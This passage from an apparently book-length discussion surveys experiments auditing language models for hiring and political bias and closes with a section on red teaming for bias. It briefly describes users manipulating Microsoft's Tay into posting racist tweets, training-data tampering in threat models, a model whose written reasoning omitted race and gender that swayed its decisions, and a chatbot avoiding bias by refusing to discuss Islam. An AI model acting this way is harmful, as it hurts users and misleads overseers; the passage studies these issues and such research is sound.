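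The usual reply is that researchers can explore freely, provided they confirm what they find on separate data. In *Female rats adopt a safety-first strategy*, the researchers studied eight rats without a registered plan, then registered a design and analysis and tested the findings on 11 more. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes a registered brain-scanning experiment whose planned analysis found nothing consistent. The researchers then explored particular regions of the brain, saw some promising results, and registered a second experiment with more participants. They make their strongest claims only about findings that appeared in both experiments.

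The campaign group could do the same. Its first 200 applications would count as exploration, and it would then register the hypothesis that the tool penalises career breaks in either sex and submit new applications to test it. Splitting a fixed sample in half makes the confidence interval about 40% wider. An AI auditor can often avoid this by submitting another few hundred applications, which costs far less than raising rats or scanning brains. The auditor needs to check that the vendor hasn't updated the tool in the meantime, or the second test will be of a different system.

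Using separate data does not address Holtz's other objection, that people may come to dismiss any criticism that isn't based on a registered study. A vendor could dismiss the complaints of women returning to work on those grounds. Their complaints can't establish how the tool treats returners in general, but they are a good reason to test that.

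## Matched-input experiments on hiring models

A matched-input test changes only one group signal, such as the name on an application, and compares the results. This avoids the campaign group's mistake of varying sex and career breaks together. Researchers have run many such tests on language models since 2023. Some found that the models favour men or White applicants, and others that they favour women or Black applicants.

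### Fictitious applicants and real employers

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, randomly gave each résumé a typically White or typically Black name, and counted the callbacks. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that the callback rate was about 6.5% for Black names and 3.2 percentage points higher for White names, so White names received about 50% more callbacks.

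Real Black and White applicants may differ on average in schooling or experience, so it is hard to isolate the effect of race in an employer's own records. Researchers address this by assigning names at random, so that the race a name suggests is unrelated to the applicant's qualifications. The method also avoids relying on employers' own accounts. Sariola (2025), in *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems*, notes that researchers use it where people might give socially acceptable answers to a survey.

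The main objection is that a name signals more than race. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that it also suggests education, income and citizenship. An employer who passes over Lakisha may be assuming that she grew up poor. Random assignment can't separate race from class, because the name signals both. The experiment still proves that the name reduces her callbacks, but showing that race is the reason requires further evidence.

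### Running the experiment on a language model

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each containing a résumé and a transcript of a recorded interview. They removed names, pronouns, colleges and other clues such as mentions of a husband or wife. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Each version got one of 20 names chosen to signal its group, and a college picked at random from three similar Texas universities. The models rated every version from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

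A language model can assess eight copies of one application, each in a separate session, whereas an employer who received all eight would notice. Each application therefore serves as its own control, so differences in the candidates' quality don't affect the comparison.

Gaebler and colleagues also asked the models to state each candidate's race and sex. The answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Without this check, a finding of no difference might only mean that the models hadn't detected the candidates' race or sex. The check doesn't answer the objection about class, because it didn't include a question about the candidates' wealth.

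The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. GPT-3.5 still showed this pattern with a reworded prompt, without the interviews, and with an added instruction to follow anti-discrimination guidelines. It also showed the pattern when a mostly White district in West Virginia replaced the racially diverse one in Texas.

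An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, used randomisation instead of matched copies. They assembled about 361,000 fictitious résumés from randomly drawn jobs, degrees and skills, and gave each a random name. With so many résumés, the groups should be almost equally qualified on average. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-3.5 scored women 0.45 points higher than men, and scored Black men 0.30 points lower than White men.

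If An and colleagues had compared only Black with White candidates, they would have found a gap of 0.07 points, which was not significant at the 5% level, because Black women scored 0.38 points above White men and almost cancelled out the penalty for Black men. These small gaps matter near a cut-off. If an employer accepted scores of 80 or more, about 35% of candidates would pass. Black men's chances would be 1.4 percentage points lower than those of similar White men, and Black women's would be 1.7 percentage points higher.

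An and colleagues later tested five models. Their summary of the research, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), reports that all five gave women higher scores and most gave Black men lower ones.

### Choosing the names

Researchers use several names per group because a test that compared only Emily with Lakisha might detect something peculiar to those two names. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024), an audit of GPT-3.5, used four names for each of eight groups, along with two anonymous versions. An anonymous version gives a rough baseline that can help show whether a gap comes from higher scores for one group or lower scores for the other.

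Using more names doesn't help if the rule for choosing them affects the answer. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two texts are. They put names on 554 résumés, compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions and selected the closest 10% for each job. With three models and nine occupations, they had 27 tests for race and 27 for gender.

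White names did significantly better in 23 of the 27 race tests. Wilson and Caliskan had chosen White names that appear about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. When they repeated the tests with White names about as common as the Black ones, Black names did better in 14 tests and White names in six. A researcher who used only one set of names could have reported a clear racial bias, but its direction would have depended on the set.

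The equally common names are better for isolating race, because they remove one other difference between the groups. The first set was meant to show what happens to real applicants, whose names do differ in frequency. But although there are 5.5 times as many White people, a typical White name need not be 5.5 times as common, since that also depends on how many different names each group uses. The counts are also rough, because the names include May, Hope, Kenya and Virginia, which often appear in text without referring to a person.

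The statistical test may also have made the results look more certain than they were. Each résumé appeared under 80 names in the race tests, so the 20 teaching résumés became 1,600 documents. The 160 selected for a teaching job could have been copies of a few résumés, yet a standard chi-square test treats them as independent. A count of significant tests also doesn't show how much harm a gap would do. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses the same data to report how severe the consequences would be.

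### Swapping the order of candidates

When a model compares two candidates, its choice can depend on which one is listed first. Suppose a model ignores gender but picks the first candidate 70% of the time. An auditor who always listed the woman first would find that the model chose women 70% of the time.

Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, separated gender bias from the effects of CV order and quality by showing each pair of CVs twice. One CV had a man's name and the other a woman's, and then he swapped the names. A model that always picks the first CV, or always picks the better one, will therefore choose the man exactly 50% of the time.

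All 22 models favoured women. Kickresume's *Optimize your gender for ChatGPT* reports that they chose the woman in 56.9% of 30,800 decisions across 70 professions. The share of pairs in which a model chose the woman both times must therefore have been about 14 percentage points higher than the share in which it chose the man both times.

Rozado also replaced the names with neutral labels and used each label equally often for men and women. The models then chose men and women equally often, which suggests that the names had caused the gap. Most models tended to pick the first candidate, so the swap was necessary.

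When Rozado had the models rate each CV separately, women's advantage was negligible, possibly because separate ratings can end in a tie, while a forced choice between two good CVs lets a slight preference decide. Whatever the reason, the 56.9% figure applies to employers who ask a model to choose between candidates, not to those who ask it for scores.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that in tests of hiring, lending and triage decisions, a candidate's place in the list had the largest effect of anything measured. It also reports that models allocating charitable aid favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of those claimants when ranking the appeals side by side.

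A ranking can change without any group gaining or losing. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) describes a simulation with search models in which every candidate in a pool had the same name. The researchers then replaced that name with another for the whole pool, so nobody could gain an advantage over the others. In pools of 50, the top candidate changed 45.5% of the time. An auditor who only counted changed rankings could mistake this instability for discrimination.

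### Adding a realistic employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with simple prompts that told the models not to discriminate. Earlier researchers had found that such instructions almost eliminated bias. Karvonen and Marks kept the instructions but added details about a real employer, such as its name, location and company culture. In some versions they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

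In the simple setting, four models with publicly available weights had racial gaps of about two percentage points or less. When Karvonen and Marks added details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed these gaps, but adding the 10% rule brought them back. Gender gaps were usually smaller and favoured women.

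Meta's description of its culture included phrases about wanting people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour minority candidates. Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases, and the gaps stayed about the same. They also found 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. Neither race nor gender appeared in the model's written reasoning for any of them, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the effect of race and gender.

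The main results all come from prompts with an anti-bias instruction, so they can't show whether the instruction itself pushed the models towards Black and female candidates. Context can also change how many candidates a model accepts. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the 10% rule, which left little room for a gap between groups to appear, so Karvonen and Marks used an older version of Claude in that condition.

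The wording of the job advertisement may also matter. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites research in which advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT carried this emphasis into its assessments of candidates.

The table compares the five main studies. Unlike one-sided tests, all of them could have detected a gap in either direction.

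| Study | Models | Applications | Result | Could it have found the opposite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | 8 chat models | 801, in eight versions each | Moderately higher ratings for women and minorities | Yes, every application appeared in every group |
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | 554 | White names ahead in 23 of 27 tests; men ahead in 14 and women in 3 | Yes, and for race it did with other names |
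| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5, later 5 models | About 361,000 | GPT-3.5: women 0.45 points higher; Black men 0.30 below White men | Yes, names were random |
| Rozado | 22 chat models | 30,800 choices between two CVs | Women chosen 56.9% of the time | Yes, each pair appeared both ways round |
| Karvonen and Marks | 3 commercial and 4 open models, plus an older Claude in one condition | 111 | Gaps of up to 12 points favouring Black and female candidates | Yes, but only for models told not to discriminate |

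It is hard to say why the results differ, because the studies used different models, names, tasks and measures. Attributing the disagreement to just one of these would repeat the campaign group's mistake.

### Models released in 2026

Gao and colleagues used a single design to test 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of about 6,000 real job postings, they created four pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. This made 24,024 pairs per model. The model answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview. They ran a similar test for gender on 13 of the models.

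The table shows the results for the oldest model and the four from 2026. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive number means White or male applicants did better.

| Model | Released | "Yes" answers in the race test | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
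| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favoured White or male applicants. Every later model favoured Black applicants or showed no significant racial gap, and favoured women or showed no significant gender gap. The largest gaps came from two models released in 2024. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black applicants by 3.01 points, and Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points.

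GPT-3.5 gave both applicants the same answer in most of the 24,024 pairs. In the other 1,396, it favoured the White name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. Gao and colleagues observe that this gap, about 2.1 percentage points, is larger than the 1.6 points found in a large experiment on US employers. The comparison is less informative than it seems because GPT-3.5 answered yes for 91% of applicants. It rejected about 10% of those with Black names and 8% of those with White names, so applicants with Black names were about a quarter more likely to be rejected. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, where most applicants got no response, those with White names received 50% more callbacks.

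Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal between generations of models, probably caused by changes in how developers train them. But their older generation consists of one model, GPT-3.5, and other researchers got different results from it. Gaebler and colleagues found that a January 2024 version rated women and minority applicants higher. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women but penalised Black men. The tasks differed, and the versions may have too, so results from this model alone can't establish that newer models have changed direction. The finding about the 2026 models is stronger because models from four developers all had small gaps or none under the same test.

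GPT-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025, answered yes for 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was supposed to be the same. This difference is unexplained and far larger than the effect of any name. It doesn't invalidate the comparisons within each test, because both members of a pair faced the same conditions.

Keita and colleagues, writing in November 2026, tested older models and asked them for salaries instead of interview decisions. They made 12 versions of 2,484 résumés and gave them to five models, each of which acted both as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert. Male versions received higher average salaries in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1% to 3%. GPT-4o-mini, as a regular recruiter, suggested $899 more for men, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it invited women to interview slightly more often. An auditor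 who measured only one of these outputs might have missed the disadvantage in the other.

However, the main experiment changed the wording as well as the applicant's identity. The male versions used words like "decisive" and the female versions used words like "empathetic", because people often describe men and women in those terms. To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues ran a further test on 300 résumés with four of the models. The "male" wording raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models when they acted as a regular recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Where these identity details had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

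### What a change of name can miss

A well-run matched-input test can show that a signal caused a difference in the setting tested. Groups may still fare unequally when the signal makes no difference. Suppose the imagined hiring tool passes fewer women because more of them have taken career breaks. Swapping men's and women's names would correctly show no effect, because the test keeps the career break, which acts as a proxy for sex, the same on both applications.

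Removing names from applications may not remove information about race or gender. Gaebler and colleagues took out names, pronouns and other obvious clues, and found that language models could still infer race and gender accurately from what was left. Pass rates for different groups of real applicants changed little after these clues were removed.

Karvonen and Marks tested college affiliation as a clue to race by adding membership of a college's alumni network to otherwise anonymous résumés. The models favoured candidates from two historically Black institutions, Howard and Morehouse, over those from Georgetown and Emory. As with names, the colleges might have signalled something other than race, such as prestige. To check, they used a separate set of texts to find the patterns in the models' internal activity that distinguished Black from White people. They then set those patterns to a neutral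 midpoint while the models read the résumés, which greatly reduced the gap. This is good evidence that race was involved, and a similar check could help with the objection that names signal class.

The invented applicants may also not resemble real ones. Gaebler and colleagues chose the names that most strongly suggested each group, but many people's names reveal little about their race, so the average effect on real applicants could be smaller. Wilson and Caliskan took their résumés from the same public collection as Keita and colleagues, so any agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than if they had used different sources. The collection's uploader says the résumés came from a commercial résumé-building site.

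Most of these experiments also test only the model's output, although a person may make the final decision. Zollo and colleagues simulated a hiring manager who read summaries of their 250 invented CVs, each of which had four versions that differed only in the name and email address. The summaries' text-quality scores differed by no more than 0.02 across the groups, but the simulated manager favoured White candidates by about 5% when reading Llama-2-7B's summaries. If that means five percentage points, it amounts to 12 or 13 of the 250 candidates.

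One pair of summaries, written by the model Qwen-2, shows how this can happen. The summary of the same CV was 1,009 characters long under the name John Harris and 733 under the name Diego Hernandez. The manager offered Harris an interview and turned Hernandez down, even though the Hernandez summary had the higher standard quality score, at 0.42 against 0.33. Zollo and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur.

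The manager was a language model, so the experiment shows only that a name can change a summary in ways that affect another model's decision. Human recruiters might react differently, because they might not notice that a summary was shorter or might read the full CV before deciding. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign each recruiter one of several summaries of the same CV, written under different names.

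## Tests of political bias in chatbots

An auditor who swaps the names on a résumé knows that an unbiased tool would treat both versions alike. It is much less clear what an unbiased chatbot would say about abortion or tariffs, so a tester has no neutral answer to compare its replies with. Many testers also expect a particular result. The Trump administration has campaigned against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025), while developers want to show that their chatbots are neutral.

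### A questionnaire for ChatGPT

Early testers mostly used questionnaires written for people. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". For each one the respondent must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers determine the respondent's position on an economic scale from left to right and on a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

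In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) used these propositions without relying on the quiz's scoring. They asked ChatGPT for its own answers and for the answers that an average Democrat and an average Republican would give, then checked which partisan's answers its own resembled. Because the model's replies vary at random, they repeated this 100 times, shuffling the propositions each time, and averaged the results.

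ChatGPT's own answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the Democrat's and −0.12 with the Republican's. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The pattern was similar for a Labour supporter in the UK (0.98) and a supporter of President Lula in Brazil (0.97). Motoki and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had a systematic left-wing bias.

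A high correlation does not always mean a strong lean. If ChatGPT's answers had been only slightly on the imagined Democrat's side of every issue, the correlation could still have been close to 1, because correlation does not measure how far apart the two sets of answers are. But ChatGPT's answers were nearly nine-tenths as spread out as the imagined Democrat's, so the measured lean was not slight.

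A bigger difficulty is that ChatGPT also supplied the partisans' opinions. The correlations compare its own answers with those it gave when impersonating a Democrat, which may not match what Democrats think. When Motoki and colleagues asked it to answer as a businessman or a member of the military, which they describe as pro-Republican groups, the answers did not follow the expected pattern, which could be a sign of either bias or poor impersonation.

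The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the same 62 propositions directly to ChatGPT and reported the results in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, published on AI Snake Oil. GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 of them, and GPT-3.5 on 33. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that Motoki and colleagues had tested text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not use. The University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, says the research used version 3.5. Both statements may be true, since OpenAI counted text-davinci-003 among its GPT-3.5 models, but most ChatGPT users would have been using a different one.

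Narayanan and Kapoor also criticised the prompt, which asked only for a list of the propositions with the model's, the Democrat's and the Republican's choices, without explanations. Another critic, Colin Fraser, reversed the order of the Democrat and the Republican, and the model's answers then matched the Republican's most of the time.

Fraser's result is the most damaging of these objections. Shuffling the propositions could not remove the effect of party order, because the prompt always asked for the Democrat's choice before the Republican's. Motoki and colleagues had run a negative control with 62 non-political questions, on which ChatGPT's answers matched both partisans equally well. But that control could not have revealed the effect, because the two partisans agreed on those questions anyway.

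In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2025) returned to the subject with a newer model, the paid version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4. This deals with the complaint about the model. They reported that ChatGPT's values differed from the average American's, but that the size and direction of the slant in its text and images depended on the theme.

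### Answers without a forced choice

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found that ten of 12 earlier studies that gave chatbots the Political Compass Test made them pick an option. When they gave ten models the four options without insisting on a choice, three of the four GPT models never chose one, and even the model that chose most often failed to do so about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 replies that did not pick an option, 63% argued for both sides and only 6% were outright refusals. Forcing a choice therefore excludes the balanced answers that would count against a finding of bias.

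Röttger and colleagues then required the models to choose an answer but varied the wording of the question. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, always landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but changing a few words could move either model further within that quarter than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions, depending on whether the question asked for its "view", its "thoughts" or something similar.

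In the last experiment, both models had to write blog posts, opinion pieces and other free text that took a clear stance. In these texts, GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 propositions that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice format, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition.

Röttger and colleagues report that the free-text answers were generally more right-leaning and more libertarian. The evidence for the shift to the right is thin, because their percentages appear to mean that four of six changed answers on economic questions moved right for GPT-3.5 and seven of ten for Mistral, which chance could easily produce. Since every change was from agreement to disagreement, the models may simply have disagreed more when they wrote at length. A tester can separate that tendency from a political lean by including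 each proposition and its opposite. In an earlier study that Röttger and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 looked much more centrist when researchers reversed the propositions.

Developers have since replaced all these models, but newer ones similarly lean in a consistent direction while their exact position varies. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families with 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other settings. Most leaned left-libertarian on average, but the instructions, language and answer format strongly affected their positions. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the questionnaire by pointing out that Rozado found the same direction of bias with a variety of political tests. This evidence is useful, but less so if the other tests also forced a choice.

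Even the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank that might welcome a finding of left-wing bias, has accepted the objection to forced choices. Its report combined four methods, one of which compared chatbots' language with that of Democratic and Republican members of Congress.

### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests based on open-ended answers in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics. One of the five is neutral, two lean mildly left or right, and two are emotionally charged. On immigration, the charged conservative prompt begins "Our country is being invaded", and the liberal one includes the phrase "racist border militarization".

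GPT-5 thinking, also one of the models tested, scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side of a legitimate debate, and refusing to answer without good reason.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier models. The GPT-5 models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. OpenAI did not say what score would have counted as a failure. The pass mark could not have been zero, because even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Without a pass mark, readers cannot judge from the 30% improvement whether the remaining bias is acceptable.

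Charged liberal prompts raised the scores more than charged conservative ones did. The models might be more easily drawn to the left, or the liberal prompts may have been more provocative. The prompts are not mirror images. On family values, the liberal prompt accuses conservatives of "stripping women of basic human rights", while the conservative one asks why so many young women are "brainwashed" into not wanting children.

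OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT conversations aren't about politics, and OpenAI didn't give the share that are. If 1% of responses are political, up to 1% of those could be biased, and if only 0.1% are political, up to 10% of those could be.

OpenAI's grader scored each answer separately, whereas Anthropic's compared two. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair made similar requests from opposing political positions. For example, one might ask for help with an argument about Democratic healthcare policy and the other about Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. Three detailed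 paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The grader also recorded refusals and whether each answer acknowledged the opposing view.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, at 97%. xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic did not set a pass mark, and it acknowledged that people disagree on how to define or measure political bias.

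Two competitors outscored Claude, which is some evidence that Anthropic did not design the test to favour its own models. However, Anthropic ran Claude with its standing instructions to be even-handed and ran GPT-5 without any standing instructions. This may account for some of the gap between Claude and GPT-5, although Gemini also ran without them and scored highest.

To check the grading, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same answers. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Chance could account for much of this agreement. If two graders each approve 90% of pairs, about the average score here, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Two language models could also share a political slant and so agree when both are wrong.

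According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes approved pairs in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, while Claude marked such pairs down because that answer didn't engage with the request. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on how the grader interpreted the instructions.

### Tests by outsiders

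Researchers can also ask people to judge chatbots' answers. In Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, without knowing which model had written each answer. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards the Democrats. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. This method measures how slanted an answer seems to readers, who may see slant in an accurate answer.

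The Washington Post tested six chatbots in 2026 and counted how often they gave arguments from only one side. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

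The Post had told the chatbots to answer in no more than 30 words. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on LessWrong, repeats the test on two of the models. The results were similar with the Post's instructions but changed a great deal as the author removed the restrictions. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
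|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe unless at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The rule is sensible, but it would be more convincing if it had been preregistered, because the author was arguing that the Post had exaggerated and every change in the table supported that argument.

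Two other language models also scored the answers more strictly, and the chatbots did worse. The graders found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. A critic could therefore report that GPT-5.5 leaned left in nearly three-quarters of its answers, while a defender could use the same answers to report that it was one-sided in fewer than a sixth.

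The outside tests agree more on the direction of bias and the ranking of models than on the size of the bias. Most find some lean to the left. Gemini ranked as the most balanced model in tests by Anthropic, the Polarization Research Lab and the Post, although the versions tested differed. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. This does not fit the idea that chatbots simply treat left-wing views as the centre, because a model that did so should have been more likely to label neutral articles as right-leaning.

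Tests in American English also miss much of the variation in political bias. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, and measured whether the neutral passages were closer to one side. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. Of the pairs of passages for and against the same position, 14.5% were uneven. The uneven pairs were mostly about gender, immigration and climate change, and all the models favoured the same side.

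*Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, while no other model did so in more than 2.8%. Leaving out pairs with refusals or rejected premises made the Qwen models look much more even-handed, so a tester who discards these pairs as missing data could hide much of the bias.

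### Three standards of neutrality

OpenAI, Anthropic and the Post all expect a chatbot to give opposing sides similar treatment. Critics of this standard argue that a chatbot should be accurate even if the facts favour one side. The LessWrong post gives the example of tariffs. There is ample evidence that they tend to do harm, and most Republicans used to cite it, so a chatbot that repeats it has not necessarily moved to the left. The LessWrong post also cites Fulay and colleagues (2024), who studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. They found that training these models purely for truthfulness gave them a modest left-leaning tendency. But facts cannot settle the many political disputes that are about values.

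Public opinion offers a third standard. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, a tool that compares language models' leanings with opinion polls. By this standard, GPT-5.5 did badly when it argued against the death penalty in the Post's test, because most Americans have supported the penalty for decades. But the result depends on whose opinions are used. Support for public healthcare is left-wing in the United States, but many conservatives in other English-speaking countries share it. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares models' predicted votes with parties' real votes. Those records don't depend on the tester's views, but they show only which parties a model resembles, not which position is neutral.

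The standards conflict on one of the Post's questions, which was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that conquest could strengthen the economy. An answer that only opposes conquest fails the Post's standard because it leaves out one side, but it passes a test of public opinion if, as the LessWrong author argues, most Republicans oppose conquest too. Accuracy can't settle the conflict, because whether to conquer is mainly a moral question.

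The claim that GPT-5.5 is politically biased, like the claim that a hiring tool is fair, can't be refuted until somebody defines the standard. A critic could make a more specific claim that can be refuted, such as that a chatbot, given no word limit, presents only left-leaning arguments in more than 5% of its answers to questions on which each side has the support of at least 30% of its own party. The repeat of the Post's test supports this claim for GPT-5.5, at 15.8%, and counts against it for Claude Opus 4.8, at 0%. Neither result is conclusive, since the 95 answers from each model covered fewer than 30 questions. The critic and the developer could agree on the claim beforehand, as in an adversarial collaboration, and test it on a larger set of questions.

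## Red teaming for bias

The Washington Post asked every chatbot the same questions. A red team would have changed the questions whenever a chatbot gave a balanced answer, and carried on until it got a slanted one. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, so a red team always hopes for a particular result. The same exercise tries to confirm a critic's belief that the system is biased and to disconfirm a developer's belief that it is fair. Its usefulness to either depends on how many different things the team tries and what it counts as a failure.

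### What security contributes

The term "red teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. American analysts used red for the Soviet Union in Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems.

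Security testers start by assuming a capable opponent and writing a threat model, which describes what that opponent wants and can do. The weakest opponent of a public chatbot can only type messages, while a stronger one might change the chatbot's settings or plant false records in its training data. The threat model limits what passing a test can show, since a chatbot that withstands a week of provocative messages may still be defenceless against someone who tampers with its training data.

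Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) recall in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that hostile users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to send racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers before the company took it down. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

A capable opponent also adapts. If a developer blocks a list of slurs, a fixed test that uses those slurs will show a large improvement, but an opponent will find insults that aren't on the list. A red team therefore attacks again after each repair. Because it adapts its attacks, the failure rate it finds can't serve as an estimate for ordinary users, as with the adaptive audits that Zhou and colleagues studied.

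Security researchers who find a flaw usually report it to the vendor and allow time to fix it before they publish. Majumdar and colleagues want a similar system for AI, with standard report forms, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and centres that pass each report to every developer whose model might share the flaw. Developers should then rank the flaws by risk, fix them and check that the fixes haven't caused new problems. That last check matters a great deal for bias, because a chatbot can stop insulting Muslims by refusing to discuss Islam at all, which would make it less useful to many Muslims.

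Majumdar and colleagues also complain that AI companies mostly attack finished models. They think a red team should challenge the plan before anyone builds anything, starting with whether the problem needs AI. At that stage, a red team for the imagined hiring tool might have asked why an unbroken career should predict good work.

### When nobody is attacking

Majumdar and colleagues concede that security methods may not transfer well to AI, because AI systems behave probabilistically and depend on the people around them. Bias is a hard case because it can occur without an attacker. A hiring tool might give a low score to a woman who submits an honest application, because she has taken a career break. A red team that thinks only about malicious users would never submit an application like hers. Red teams therefore also have to think about ordinary users, particularly those the developer didn't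 have in mind.

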